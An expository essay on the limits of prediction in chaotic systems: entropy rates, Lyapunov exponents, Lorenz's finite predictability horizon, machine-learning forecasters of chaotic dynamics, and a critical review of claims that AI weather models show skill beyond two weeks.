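A system with d variables has d Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction. A small ball of possible states stretches along the directions with positive exponents and shrinks along those with negative ones. An observer with limited resolution loses sight of the shrinking, because the ball is already too thin to measure, and sees only the stretching. This suggests Pesin's identity:

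h_KS = sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents.

In general this is only an upper bound on the entropy. Equality requires dynamics that are smooth enough (slightly more than once differentiable) and a long-run distribution that spreads smoothly along the stretching directions. In the logistic map, for example, equality fails for a population that starts at exactly x = 0. It stays there forever, so its entropy is zero, but the slope at 0 is 4, so the exponent there is 2 bits per step. The exponent measures how fast nearby states separate, but this trajectory's long-run distribution is a single point and includes none of those states.

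In Lorenz's 1963 system, any volume of states shrinks exponentially at a rate of 10 + 8/3 + 1, or 13.7 per time unit, so the three Lyapunov exponents add up to −13.7. One exponent is zero, because two states on the same trajectory, one slightly ahead, don't separate exponentially. The largest is 0.90, so the third must be about −14.6. Since only the largest is positive, h_KS is 0.90 nats, or 1.3 bits, per time unit. A model that saw a fine-grained frame of this system every 0.1 time units, with the whole past available, would have an entropy floor of about 0.13 bits per frame.

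The limit so far applies to the average over trajectories, but Brudno's theorem implies that it also holds for almost every individual trajectory. As *Recurrence, dimensions and Lyapunov exponents* explains, Brudno showed that for almost every starting point, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the first N entries of the cell record, divided by N, tends to the record's entropy rate. White later strengthened the result. A standard coding method can use a predictor's probabilities to compress the record into a file of about B bits, where B is the predictor's total log loss in bits. If a computable predictor had an average log loss below the entropy rate, this file plus the predictor's own program would, for large N, be shorter than the shortest program that prints the record. So no computable predictor can have an average loss below the entropy rate on these trajectories,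 however large it is or however it got its parameters.

"Almost every" leaves out exceptions such as θ = 2/5, which alternates with 4/5 forever. These exceptions have total probability zero. The theorem also needs a reasonable choice of cells. *Effective symbolic dynamics, random points, statistical behavior, complexity and entropy* (2008) reports Brudno's observation that if every possible choice is allowed, including ones that no computer could describe, the complexity of a single non-repeating trajectory usually comes out infinite. Real instruments don't have this problem. By Solomonoff's bound, from the previous section, an ideal learner's average loss approaches the entropy rate from above.

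### Entropy at a given resolution

The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is defined for an observer who can make the cells as small as necessary. An instrument has a fixed resolution, so the ε-entropy, h(ε), is more useful. It is the information per unit time needed to reproduce a trajectory to within an accuracy ε. Shannon and Kolmogorov introduced it, and in the 1990s Pierre Gaspard and Xiao-Jing Wang used it to compare many kinds of chaotic and random processes.

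As ε shrinks, h(ε) for a chaotic system rises and then levels off at h_KS. *Brownian motion and diffusion* puts the start of this plateau at a resolution set by the smallest characteristic length in the system. For a random signal, h(ε) keeps growing as ε shrinks. For the position of a particle on a random walk, it grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the entropy rate.

In principle, the plateau in h(ε) distinguishes chaos from noise, but in practice it rarely does, because it may appear only at resolutions far finer than any instrument can achieve. Gaspard and colleagues tracked a Brownian particle in a liquid and took the entropy of its path as evidence that the liquid's molecules move chaotically. *Chaos or Noise* objects that the data had limited resolution and length, and that a non-chaotic system with a little noise can look the same. The entropy of the liquid should be proportional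 to its number of molecules, so the plateau is out of reach. The dispute matters less for predicting the record, because the lowest achievable loss at the instrument's resolution is h(ε) whether the system is chaotic or non-chaotic with a little noise.

Resolution matters most in turbulence. Boffetta and colleagues estimate the entropy rate h(ε) for a probe that measures wind speed at one point. Large eddies sweep small ones past the probe, so the speed changes by about t^(1/3) over a time t, and a change of size ε takes a time of about ε³. The entropy rate is therefore about ε⁻³, and halving ε multiplies it by 8. The entropy rate of the whole flow rises much faster. Eddies with speed ε have a size of about ε³, so a given volume holds about ε⁻⁹ of them, and each renews itself in a time of about ε². The entropy rate is then about ε⁻¹¹, and halving ε multiplies it by 2,048. This growth stops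 only at the scale where viscosity smooths the flow. These are scaling estimates, not measurements, and the one-point figure replaced an earlier estimate of ε⁻² that left out the sweeping.

### When large errors grow more slowly than small ones

The horizon formula also assumes that errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. Boffetta and colleagues give a simple example where this assumption fails badly. A variable y follows the logistic map at r = 4 and pushes, with strength 10⁻⁵, a point that otherwise rotates at a steady rate. Together they form one chaotic system with a Lyapunov exponent of about ln 2. For an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in y and a tolerance of 0.1 in the point's position, the formula gives a horizon of about 30 steps.

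The formula holds for y, which becomes unpredictable after about 33 steps. After that, y disturbs the rotating point only by random pushes of about 10⁻⁵ each. These add up like a random walk, so the error in the point's position grows as the square root of time and takes roughly 10⁸ steps to reach 0.1. Similarly, the pull of a chaotic asteroid on two planets makes the whole system formally chaotic, but we can still forecast the planets for a very long time if the asteroid is light enough.

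The finite-size Lyapunov exponent, λ(δ), measures how fast an error of size δ grows. It is the logarithm of a fixed growth factor, such as 2, divided by the average time the error takes to grow by that factor. For very small δ it equals the ordinary Lyapunov exponent, which describes infinitesimal errors. For larger δ it can be much smaller, and the prediction horizon depends on the growth rate at the error sizes the user cares about. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* finds that, in a model atmosphere with fast and slow variables, the horizon no longer depends on the ordinary exponent once the initial error is large.

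In those examples, large errors grow slowly, which helps prediction. But if small errors grow faster than large ones, reducing the initial error may improve prediction very little.

### Flows that have a finite horizon

In ordinary chaos, better measurements lengthen the forecast slowly but without limit. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that the range of predictability of some fluids cannot be lengthened by reducing the observation error to any value greater than zero (passage reprinted in *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics*, 2021). He called these fluids "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems", although their equations contain no randomness.

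A turbulent flow contains eddies of every size, and small ones turn over faster than large ones. Suppose that a forecaster knows everything perfectly except the smallest eddies. The forecast of those eddies fails within about one of their turnover times. The errors then spread to eddies twice as large, whose forecast fails after about one of their own turnover times, and so on up to the largest. The prediction horizon is the sum of all these times. If that sum stays finite as the smallest eddies get smaller, the horizon is limited no matter how small the unknown eddies are.

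That depends on how the flow's energy is distributed. Let E(k) be the kinetic energy per unit of wavenumber k, where k is roughly one over the eddy size. Eddies near k have a speed of about √(kE(k)) and a size of about 1/k, so they turn over in a time

τ(k) ≈ k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2).

If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), then τ(k) is proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2).

For three-dimensional turbulence p is 5/3, and τ is proportional to k^(−2/3). Each halving of the eddy size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. In units of the largest eddy's turnover time, the sum is

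1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7.

For p = 3, which is typical of two-dimensional turbulence at scales smaller than the stirring scale, the exponent is zero. Eddies of all sizes then take equally long to turn over, so every halving adds a full turnover time and the sum diverges.

| Eddy size where the error starts (largest = 1) | Horizon for k^(−5/3) | Horizon for k^(−3) |
|---|---|---|
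| 1/2 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 1/16 | 2.43 | 5 |
| 1/512 | 2.68 | 10 |
| 1/524,288 | 2.70 | 20 |
| Ever smaller | 2.70 | No limit |

Observing eddies about a thousand times smaller, 1/524,288 instead of 1/512, adds 10 turnover times to the horizon in the right-hand column but only 0.03 in the middle one. The 2.7 is a rough figure because it assumes that errors spread to eddies exactly twice as large at each step and spend exactly one turnover time at each size. Regardless of those assumptions, the sum converges if p is below 3 and diverges otherwise.

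*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) puts the same idea in terms of error size. Suppose that an error δ grows at a rate aδ^(−β), so that smaller errors grow faster. Then dδ/dt = aδ^(1−β), and the time to grow from δ₀ to Δ is

T = (Δ^β − δ₀^β)/(aβ).

As δ₀ goes to zero, T approaches a finite limit, Δ^β/(aβ). If β = 0, the growth rate is constant and the logarithmic formula applies again. For k^(−5/3) turbulence, β is 2 because eddies with speed δ turn over in a time proportional to δ². Studies of this kind have put the limit for the atmosphere at one to two weeks.

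For the logistic map, the entropy floor at any lead time falls to zero if the starting state is given to enough digits. But in a flow like Lorenz's, the floor for the large eddies at lead times well past the horizon stays at the climatological value for any initial error above zero, however small.

A real fluid has viscosity, which wipes out eddies below a certain size. Errors smaller than that grow at a constant rate again, so better measurements do keep lengthening the prediction horizon, but only slightly. In a flow with a Reynolds number of 10⁸ (a measure of how weak viscosity is), the smallest eddies turn over about 10,000 times faster than the largest. If errors grow by a factor of e in each of those short turnovers, a tenfold better measurement extends the horizon by about 0.0002 of a large-eddy turnover time.

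Nobody has proved that the full equations of fluid motion have this prediction horizon. Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, calls the horizon "apparent" and distinguishes it from the chaos of Lorenz's 1963 equations.

A more specific criticism of Lorenz's model is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow, whose natural spectrum is closer to k^(−3), but emphasised results for a k^(−5/3) spectrum. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* applies the model to both kinds of flow, with an equation suited to each spectrum. The k^(−5/3) flow had a limited prediction horizon and the k^(−3) flow did not, which supports Lorenz's theory despite the mismatch. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) challenges Lorenz's picture more strongly, arguing that in two-dimensional flow the interaction of many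 eddies can improve the predictability of the large-scale motion.

Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulated forecasts, for two winter storms, whose initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such forecasts may often fail because of initial errors at large scales, not only because of errors that spread up from the smallest scales. I think this is compatible with Lorenz's argument, which gives the forecast horizon that would remain in the best case, with all large-scale errors removed.

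### How long trained models keep up

Lorenz noticed in 1963 that someone who had never seen his equations could still forecast the system from his plots, by predicting each peak of z from the previous one. The forecast would be limited by the accuracy of the plots and of the starting values. The same limits apply to a trained network, which takes the place of the plots. Boffetta and colleagues note that in a chaotic system a small error in the rule has about the same effect as an initial error of the same size. An imperfect model therefore has a finite prediction horizon even if it starts from perfect data.

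Researchers usually report how long a forecast stays accurate in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) made the broadest comparison, testing 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems of a few variables each. Each method trained on the early part of a simulated trajectory, then continued it by feeding its own predictions back in. The best models stayed accurate for 14 ± 2 Lyapunov times on average. One of them, NBEATS, a network built for general time series, followed the Mackey-Glass equation for about 22. Gilpin compares these results with about 10 for single systems in other recent work, about 5 before large machine-learning models, and a target of about 1 in a 1991 forecasting competition.

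The large general-purpose models did best when they had plenty of data, and methods with some physics built in did better when data were scarce. Among the best models, accuracy was only weakly related to a system's Lyapunov exponent. Gilpin infers that model scale and data limited accuracy more than the systems themselves did. The horizon formula supports this. If the tolerance is a quarter of the system's range, 14 Lyapunov times correspond to an initial error of about two ten-millionths of the range. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, enough for roughly 35 Lyapunov times. Most of the loss at lead times between 14 and 35 Lyapunov times would then be reducible.

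For measured data, with the same tolerance, a starting error of 1% of the range allows about 3 Lyapunov times, and an error of 5% allows 1.6. These figures are rough because combining many past readings can locate the state better than one reading does. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modelling, accordingly treats a valid prediction time of about one Lyapunov time as a good result, and attributes the reported values above 10 to noise-free benchmarks. The valid prediction time is how long the forecast error stays below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% of the range to 40% adds 1.4 Lyapunov times to any forecast whose error is still growing exponentially.

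This makes results from different papers hard to compare. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) also uses 135 chaotic systems. Its forecasters were given 312 points, about three Lyapunov times, and had to predict the next five Lyapunov times. The best one, which needs no training, stayed within the error threshold for just over 1 Lyapunov time on average, longer than any trained baseline. That is less than a tenth of Gilpin's figure, but the threshold was fairly strict, the history was short, and no forecast could have scored above 5.

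The newer approach is to train one model on many systems and then test it on new ones. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, trained a transformer on 20,000 synthetic chaotic systems found by an evolutionary search. Without further training, it forecast new systems, including some that vary in space, a type its training data did not contain. *ChaosNexus* (2025) describes a similar model that, with no training on the target weather data, beat baselines fine-tuned on up to 473,000 samples of it. These models seem to learn general patterns in how such systems move, which reduces the error in the rule but cannot supply missing digits of the starting state.

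The gain has limits even without noise. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a simulated food chain. Its forecasts were accurate for several cycles, then drifted away from the true trajectory. Chronos-2, a general time-series model, had limited accuracy even at short range.

Beyond the prediction horizon, the best available forecast is the system's long-run distribution, which a model can still get right. Lai and colleagues report that Panda's forecasts are accurate in the short term and also preserve long-run statistics. Some methods in Gilpin's comparison failed to preserve them. A few simple ones fitted a small constant drift to the training data, so their forecasts moved steadily out of the region the system can occupy and at long lead times did worse than the historical record.

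## How far ahead can the weather be predicted?

Most meteorologists put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit it to Edward Lorenz. Errors in an early computer model of the global atmosphere doubled about every five days, and extrapolating from that rate gave the two-week limit.

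At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, so the figure depended on the size of the initial errors. With a constant five-day doubling time, each halving of the initial error would add five days to the forecast. Lorenz's 1969 argument about fast small eddies happens to give a similar horizon, but it implies that better observations cannot extend that horizon much.

Lorenz's 1969 model isn't a reliable source for the number either. Vonich and Hakim cite recent papers by Shen and colleagues, who argue that the model illustrates chaos well but leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed storms. Lorenz later acknowledged this criticism.

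The limit also depends on what is being predicted. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, notes that the two-week figure traditionally refers to the 500 hPa height, the altitude (about 5.5 km) where air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. Maps of this height show the large-scale flow that steers weather systems. The limit is only one to two days for rainfall from individual storm systems, and one to three days for the strength of a tropical cyclone that has reached its peak.

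### Practical and intrinsic limits

Practical predictability is how far ahead we can forecast with today's observations and models. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead we could forecast with a nearly perfect model and starting state. The practical limit is partly due to model errors, which are reducible loss. The intrinsic limit concerns only the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have, and how far that loss would fall if the inputs kept improving.

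The two limits differ because large and tiny errors grow differently. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, explain that today's starting errors are large, spread over thousands of kilometres, and grow exponentially at about the same rate on all scales. In the physical weather model they used, these wind errors doubled roughly every 20 hours, far faster than in Charney's day.

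Zhang and colleagues described in 2007 how tiny errors grow in three stages. The errors first grow rapidly inside thunderstorms, where condensing water releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the cloud patterns no longer match those of a forecast without the errors. Gravity waves then carry the differences outward while the wind and pressure adjust to each other. Finally, the differences grow to the size of whole weather systems and then of the planet's largest atmospheric waves. The initial errors in current forecasts are large enough to start at the last stage.

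Selz and Craig estimate that better observations will steadily improve forecasts until the starting error falls to about 10% to 20% of today's level. Until then, ordinary exponential growth of errors dominates. Once the starting error is smaller than that, fast error growth from small scales dominates, and further improvements in observations help less and less. The butterfly effect may already limit forecasts significantly in some weather situations, and researchers are still studying this.

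### Experiments with physical models

Nobody can rerun the atmosphere from a slightly different start, so researchers rerun a model instead. In a twin experiment, one run represents the real weather, and the other is a forecast that starts from the same state plus a small perturbation. Both runs use the same equations, so the perturbation causes every difference between them. The horizon is the lead time at which the two runs differ as much as two unrelated weather maps.

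Vonich and Hakim cite these modern estimates:

| Study | Method | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Starting error of current operational forecasts cut to a tenth | About 15 days in the mid-latitudes |
| Judt, 2018 and 2020 | Twin runs of a global model that simulates thunderstorms directly | 17 days in the mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015 | Ensemble forecasts, which average over random errors | Up to about 23 days |

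For comparison, the main version of Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, currently gives useful forecasts of the 500 hPa height for 9.3 days (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*). A forecast is "useful" here if its anomaly correlation, the correlation between forecast and actual departures from the seasonal normal, is above 0.6. If Zhang's estimate is right, starting states ten times as accurate would give mid-latitude forecasters five or six extra days.

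The ensemble figure is the longest because predicting the broad weather pattern is easier than predicting its details. Averaging many forecasts removes the details that have become unpredictable and leaves the pattern, so the average can retain skill even when no individual forecast still gives the right position of a particular storm.

A twin experiment measures the model's prediction horizon, which matches the atmosphere's only if errors grow the same way in both. Selz and Craig ran ICON, a German physical model, from nearly identical states on grids of 20 km and 2.5 km. After three days, the coarse version had about a quarter of the error energy (the squared wind difference) of the fine one. The coarse version estimates the effect of thunderstorms with a simplified formula, a method known to slow error growth. The fine version simulates the storms, but five three-day runs from one date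 took 1.3 million processor-core hours. Estimates of the intrinsic limit therefore tend to rest on few cases.

### Choosing the starting state with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would have let a model follow the real weather for more than two weeks.

They used a version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, that has a one-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator) and 36.7 million parameters. GraphCast uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours earlier to predict its state six hours ahead, then runs on its own output to forecast further. It was trained on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reanalysis (a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model).

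Training a neural network involves computing how the loss changes with each parameter. The same calculation can give the change with each input. Vonich and Hakim kept GraphCast's parameters fixed and adjusted the inputs:

1. Start from the ERA5 state for a given date and forecast two days ahead.
2. Compare every six-hourly step with what ERA5 records for those two days.
3. Work out how the squared error would change with each of the roughly 10.8 million input numbers, and shift them all slightly in the direction that lowers it.
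4. Repeat up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and carry on from the improved state.

They did this for 732 start times, at midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020, with forecasts of up to 14 days. For 61 of those dates they used more precise arithmetic and extended the forecasts to 32 days, where the graphics card ran out of memory.

At ten days, the squared error was on average 86% lower than for forecasts from the ordinary ERA5 states, and the reduction ranged from 77% to 91% across all dates. In the 61 long runs, the error at day 15 was about the same as that of ordinary forecasts at day 5. The anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33.

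The changes to the starting states were small, about the size of the errors that meteorologists expect in such states. The typical change to the temperature 1.5 km up was 0.33 °C. Averaged over the year, the changes strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon data suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so some of this strengthening probably corrects a real error. But adding the average change to every starting state improved the forecasts by only 1% to 2%, so nearly all of the gain came from changes specific to each date.

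Vonich and Hakim define the predictability limit as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the forecast error. They argue that if small-scale errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state would produce a skillful forecast beyond that. Because some starting states do, they infer that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days, and that fast-growing small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

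### How much of the answer went into the input?

This inference has a gap, because the optimiser had access to the weather it was supposed to forecast. If a real coin is tossed 33 times, some starting value of the logistic map from the previous section reproduces the whole record, with readings above 1/2 standing for heads and readings below it for tails. Anyone who has the record can find that value by working backwards to the right 33 binary digits. A forecast from that value gets every toss right, but the coin is no more predictable than before.

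The entropy floor assumes that the inputs are fixed before the outcome is known. Vonich and Hakim's inputs depend on the outcome, so their low error is weak evidence about the floor for a forecaster who has only present observations. They describe their result as an existence proof and say they have no way to find these starting states in real time. The existence of a starting state that leads to the right weather is compatible with a two-week limit. Such a limit implies that many different futures are consistent with any realistic measurement of the present, and a model may still be able to produce the one that occurred.

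A stronger defence is that the input is too small to store the 32-day record it has to match. Vonich and Hakim calculate that the adjustable numbers amount to about 1.6% of the numbers in that record, which rules out copying it value by value. But neighbouring grid points and successive weather maps resemble each other, and the optimiser only has to encode what an ordinary forecast gets wrong. If that took 10,000 new numbers a day (a figure chosen only for illustration), 32 days would need 320,000 numbers, or 3% of the adjustable inputs.

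Vonich and Hakim (2026) undermine this defence further in their follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the ERA5 starting state unchanged and instead adjusted GraphCast's parameters, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. They used low-rank adaptation, which changes a large table of parameters by adding the product of two much smaller ones. With 90,112 adjustable numbers, the error at ten days fell by 86%, about as much as with an optimised starting state. With only 1,536, less than a thousandth of one percent of the number of values in the ten-day record being fitted, it still fell by 71%. The number of adjustable parameters is therefore a poor guide to how closely a model can fit weather that has already happened.

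Details of the original experiment also suggest fitting. Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days when using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic because longer forecasts needed ever finer adjustments to the starting state, and numbers with about seven digits couldn't hold them. Chaos would produce this pattern. Rounding inside the calculation may be part of the problem, but no instrument will ever measure the starting state more finely than one part in ten million, as the longer forecasts would require.

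In the experiments that used 14 days of data to optimise the starting state, errors after day 14 began to grow at the rate seen early in an ordinary forecast, and the advantage was gone by about day 30. A fresh forecast started on day 14 from a good estimate of the weather would do roughly the same. In the 32-day experiments, statistically significant skill ended on day 33. The fit had been getting worse well before then, with the anomaly correlation dropping below 0.6 on day 27.5, so the 33-day limit does not simply reflect the length of the optimisation window. Still, no run in the study kept its skill for 30 days beyond the data used to choose its starting state.

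### The checks

Vonich and Hakim anticipated some of these objections and ran several tests. In the most informative one, they gave the optimised starting states to Pangu-Weather, which has a different architecture and a finer grid. If the optimisation had corrected errors in the description of the atmosphere, any good model should forecast better from these states.

Pangu-Weather benefited much less. Its gain peaked on day four, when its squared error for the 500 hPa height was 21% lower than with ordinary starting states, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some individual forecasts got worse. Vonich and Hakim had found similar gains in both models in an earlier case study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. They concluded then that GraphCast's own errors were not an important part of the result, but the larger sample contradicted that conclusion.

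Pangu-Weather's 21% error reduction is equivalent to about three hours of extra lead time if squared wind errors grow by a factor of about 5.5 a day, as they do in ICON. Errors grow more slowly by day four, so the true gain is probably larger, but it is still a matter of hours, whereas GraphCast gained ten days. The comparison is a little unfair to Pangu-Weather, which accepts only one of the two optimised input times and takes no vertical wind or rainfall, and regridding the states adds further error. Even so, all the evidence for skill beyond two weeks comes from GraphCast, the model used to construct the starting states.

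For 12 dates, Vonich and Hakim repeated the procedure with MERRA-2, a separate reanalysis from NASA, and the error fell by as much as before or slightly more. So the gains don't depend on scoring GraphCast against the dataset it trained on. But the optimiser still had access to the later weather, through a different archive.

They also tested whether the gains came from smoothing. A model can lower its squared error at long range by blurring its maps towards the average, like the 20 °C forecast in the earlier cold-front example. The optimised forecasts varied about as much as the real weather in most variables, and their patterns matched it better, so blurring does not explain the gains. Fitting to the known outcome could still explain them, because it would produce the same results on this test.

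Finally, they considered whether the optimised states resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. They thought this unlikely because adversarial attacks increase the error, whereas their procedure reduces it. This distinction is weak because an attack can also push a network towards a chosen output, which means reducing the distance to a target, as their procedure does. Their better argument is that the error stopped falling at a similar level for all 732 dates, even with ten times as many steps. This shows that the optimiser can't fit just anything, but it doesn't show how much the optimiser did fit.

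### The November follow-up

The November paper makes the Pangu-Weather test part of the procedure. At each step, the optimiser proposes changes to the starting state and to GraphCast's parameters. Vonich and Hakim accept the new starting state only if it improves the ten-day forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. If it helps only GraphCast, they reject it and change the parameters instead.

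Without this rule, the optimised starting state alone cut GraphCast's error by 79% and Pangu-Weather's by 14%, averaged over the ten days. With the rule, the reductions were 31% and 21%. (These are reductions in the root-mean-square error of the 500 hPa height, so they aren't directly comparable with the 86% above.) More than half of GraphCast's gain from the starting state was therefore specific to GraphCast. The rule did not reduce the total gain much. GraphCast with both the accepted starting state and the altered parameters still had 75% less error.

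The changes to GraphCast's parameters do little without the starting states they were fitted alongside, which suggests that they don't simply repair flaws in the model. With ordinary ERA5 states, they improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse by day five. Vonich and Hakim accept that the changes could be overfitted, matching one particular stretch of weather without capturing anything general.

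Before adding the rule, they had varied how much of the correction went into the starting state and how much into the parameters. The total gain stayed between 74% and 80%. So we can't tell from a good fit to the later weather whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When they allowed a different set of parameters for each forecast day, the squared error over ten days fell by 87%, against 79% for an optimised starting state alone. We would expect this extra freedom to give a closer fit whether or not the corrections were meaningful.

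They now write that this "raises uncertainty" about their earlier reading of the 30-day result as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit, and they leave open where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. Until someone settles that question, I don't think the 30-day figure is strong evidence. The new experiments also stop at ten days, so they can't confirm or rule out skill beyond two weeks. Even the 31% may include errors that the two AI models share, since both were trained on ERA5.

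### Can AI models measure the limit?

We can use a model to measure the intrinsic limit only if tiny errors grow in it as they do in the atmosphere. In AI weather models they apparently do not, which would be a problem even if nobody had used the later weather.

Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather with ICON in 2023. They started both models from the weather of 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America, and made five slightly different copies of the starting state. The differences were as large as the uncertainty in current forecasts in one experiment and a thousand times smaller in the other. Selz and Craig then measured how fast the copies drifted apart over three days.

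With realistic errors, the two models behaved similarly, though Pangu-Weather lost some spread on the first day and ended with about half as much error energy as ICON. With tiny errors, ICON's copies separated extremely fast in the first three hours and slowed to the ordinary growth rate after about two days. In Pangu-Weather, the error energy only tripled over the three days and ended about 100,000 times lower than in ICON. Pangu-Weather's errors also grew in nearly the same places whether they started tiny or realistic, while in ICON the two maps of error growth had little in common.

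AI models such as Pangu-Weather are poorly suited to testing whether weather prediction has a finite limit, because errors in them grow at the same rate whatever their size. With that kind of growth, better starting states lengthen the forecast without limit. A researcher using Pangu-Weather would therefore find no limit, even if the atmosphere had one of exactly two weeks.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, extended the test to six AI systems, including a diffusion model (which generates forecasts by removing noise step by step), a hybrid that solves the equations of air motion and uses a network for the rest, and GraphCast. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast error growth. Others showed fast growth and even signs of a finite limit, but this behaviour came from numerical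 noise. Some models behaved differently when the same program ran on a different type of processor. An AI model that appears to have a predictability limit may therefore be no more informative than one that doesn't.

GraphCast shows the same pattern in Vonich and Hakim's twin experiment. Small errors shrank at first and then doubled about once a day, with no burst of rapid growth. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this may not be a defect, because the real large-scale atmosphere might be insensitive to small-scale errors. That is possible, but GraphCast's error growth can't be used as evidence for it. The only other support is that the optimised forecasts followed the real weather, which is again subject to the problem of hindsight.

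Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They found that the effect partly returns in Pangu-Weather's one-hour version, where tiny errors grow quickly. When they ran that version continuously, its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. At least in this family of models, the version whose errors grow most like ICON's therefore produces the worst forecasts.

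Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution, however, that the standard picture of the butterfly effect comes largely from numerical models, which have known faults. Disagreement with ICON therefore does not prove an AI model wrong. Nobody has observed a tiny error growing in the real atmosphere, because that would require a second, nearly identical atmosphere for comparison. Selz and Craig's conclusions are strongest as a comparison between two kinds of model.

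### A limit defined by whether training works

Kieu proposes another way to find the horizon. Most AI weather models learn to predict one short step ahead and repeat it. Kieu also trained 13 separate networks, each of which predicts the weather at one lead time, from 6 hours to 10 days, directly from the current weather.

If the weather in T days is predictable from the weather now, the two must be related, and a network with enough data should be able to learn the relation. Training will fail to converge if chaos has magnified the errors in the starting data until no relation is left. The predictability limit is the shortest lead time at which this happens, where the mutual information between the input and the target reaches zero. At that point, a network trained on squared error would predict the long-run average, so in practice the failure would show up as doing no better than climatology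 on new data.

This definition avoids the hindsight problem, because the network forecasts new cases from inputs that nobody adjusted afterwards. It measures practical predictability, since the inputs contain ERA5's errors. It also doesn't depend on how errors grow inside a model, because the network forecasts in a single step.

Its weakness is that training can also fail because the network is too small or there is too little data, so the lead time at which training fails is only a lower bound on the true horizon. Kieu's network had about two million parameters and a grid of roughly 5 degrees, and it was trained on 40 years of hourly data, in which one hour's weather is almost the same as the next hour's. Kieu found that the direct approach gave better forecasts and a longer predictable range than repeating short steps, but the longest lead time was ten days, too short to test the two-week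 figure.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

Researchers largely agree that single forecasts of the large-scale flow are useful for nine or ten days, and that forecasts of averages and probabilities can stay informative for longer. Physical models suggest that much better starting states would add several days to single forecasts. The review *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have begun to rival physical models in probability forecasts about a month ahead.

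Researchers disagree about the intrinsic limit of weather prediction. Estimates from physical models that simulate thunderstorms are roughly two to three weeks, and Lorenz's theory explains why there should be a limit. Vonich and Hakim argue that small-scale errors may hardly affect the large-scale flow, but their main evidence is the 30-day result that they now doubt. Beucler and colleagues write that skill beyond two weeks can arise "within AI models" when researchers optimise the starting state, which seems about right.

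Two tests could narrow the disagreement. One, suggested by Vonich and Hakim, is to run a physical model from the optimised starting states. If its forecasts also kept their skill for a month, the skill could not be due to GraphCast's peculiarities. The other is to compare those starting states with observations that went into neither the optimisation nor ERA5. If the optimised states describe the atmosphere better, rather than merely encoding later weather, they should match these observations more closely than ERA5 does.

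## Noise in the measuring instrument

Every weather observation and every frame of video comes from an instrument. Some of the noise in these readings is due to physical limits and would remain even in a perfect instrument, but engineers can reduce the rest.

Photons from a steady lamp arrive at a camera pixel independently and at random times, so the number the pixel counts varies from one exposure to the next. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average therefore has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the signal, and one that collects 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. This variation, called photon shot noise, is the main source of noise in photographs, according to *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018). Even a sensor that detected every photon would have this noise, and only collecting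 more light reduces it relative to the signal.

Read noise comes from the electronics that turn the charge in each pixel into a number. It is the same size in dark and bright pixels, and better circuits reduce it. Quantisation rounds the result to the nearest step the instrument can record, and the designer chooses the step size. Steps much larger than the other noise lose information about the signal, while much smaller steps mostly add digits of noise.

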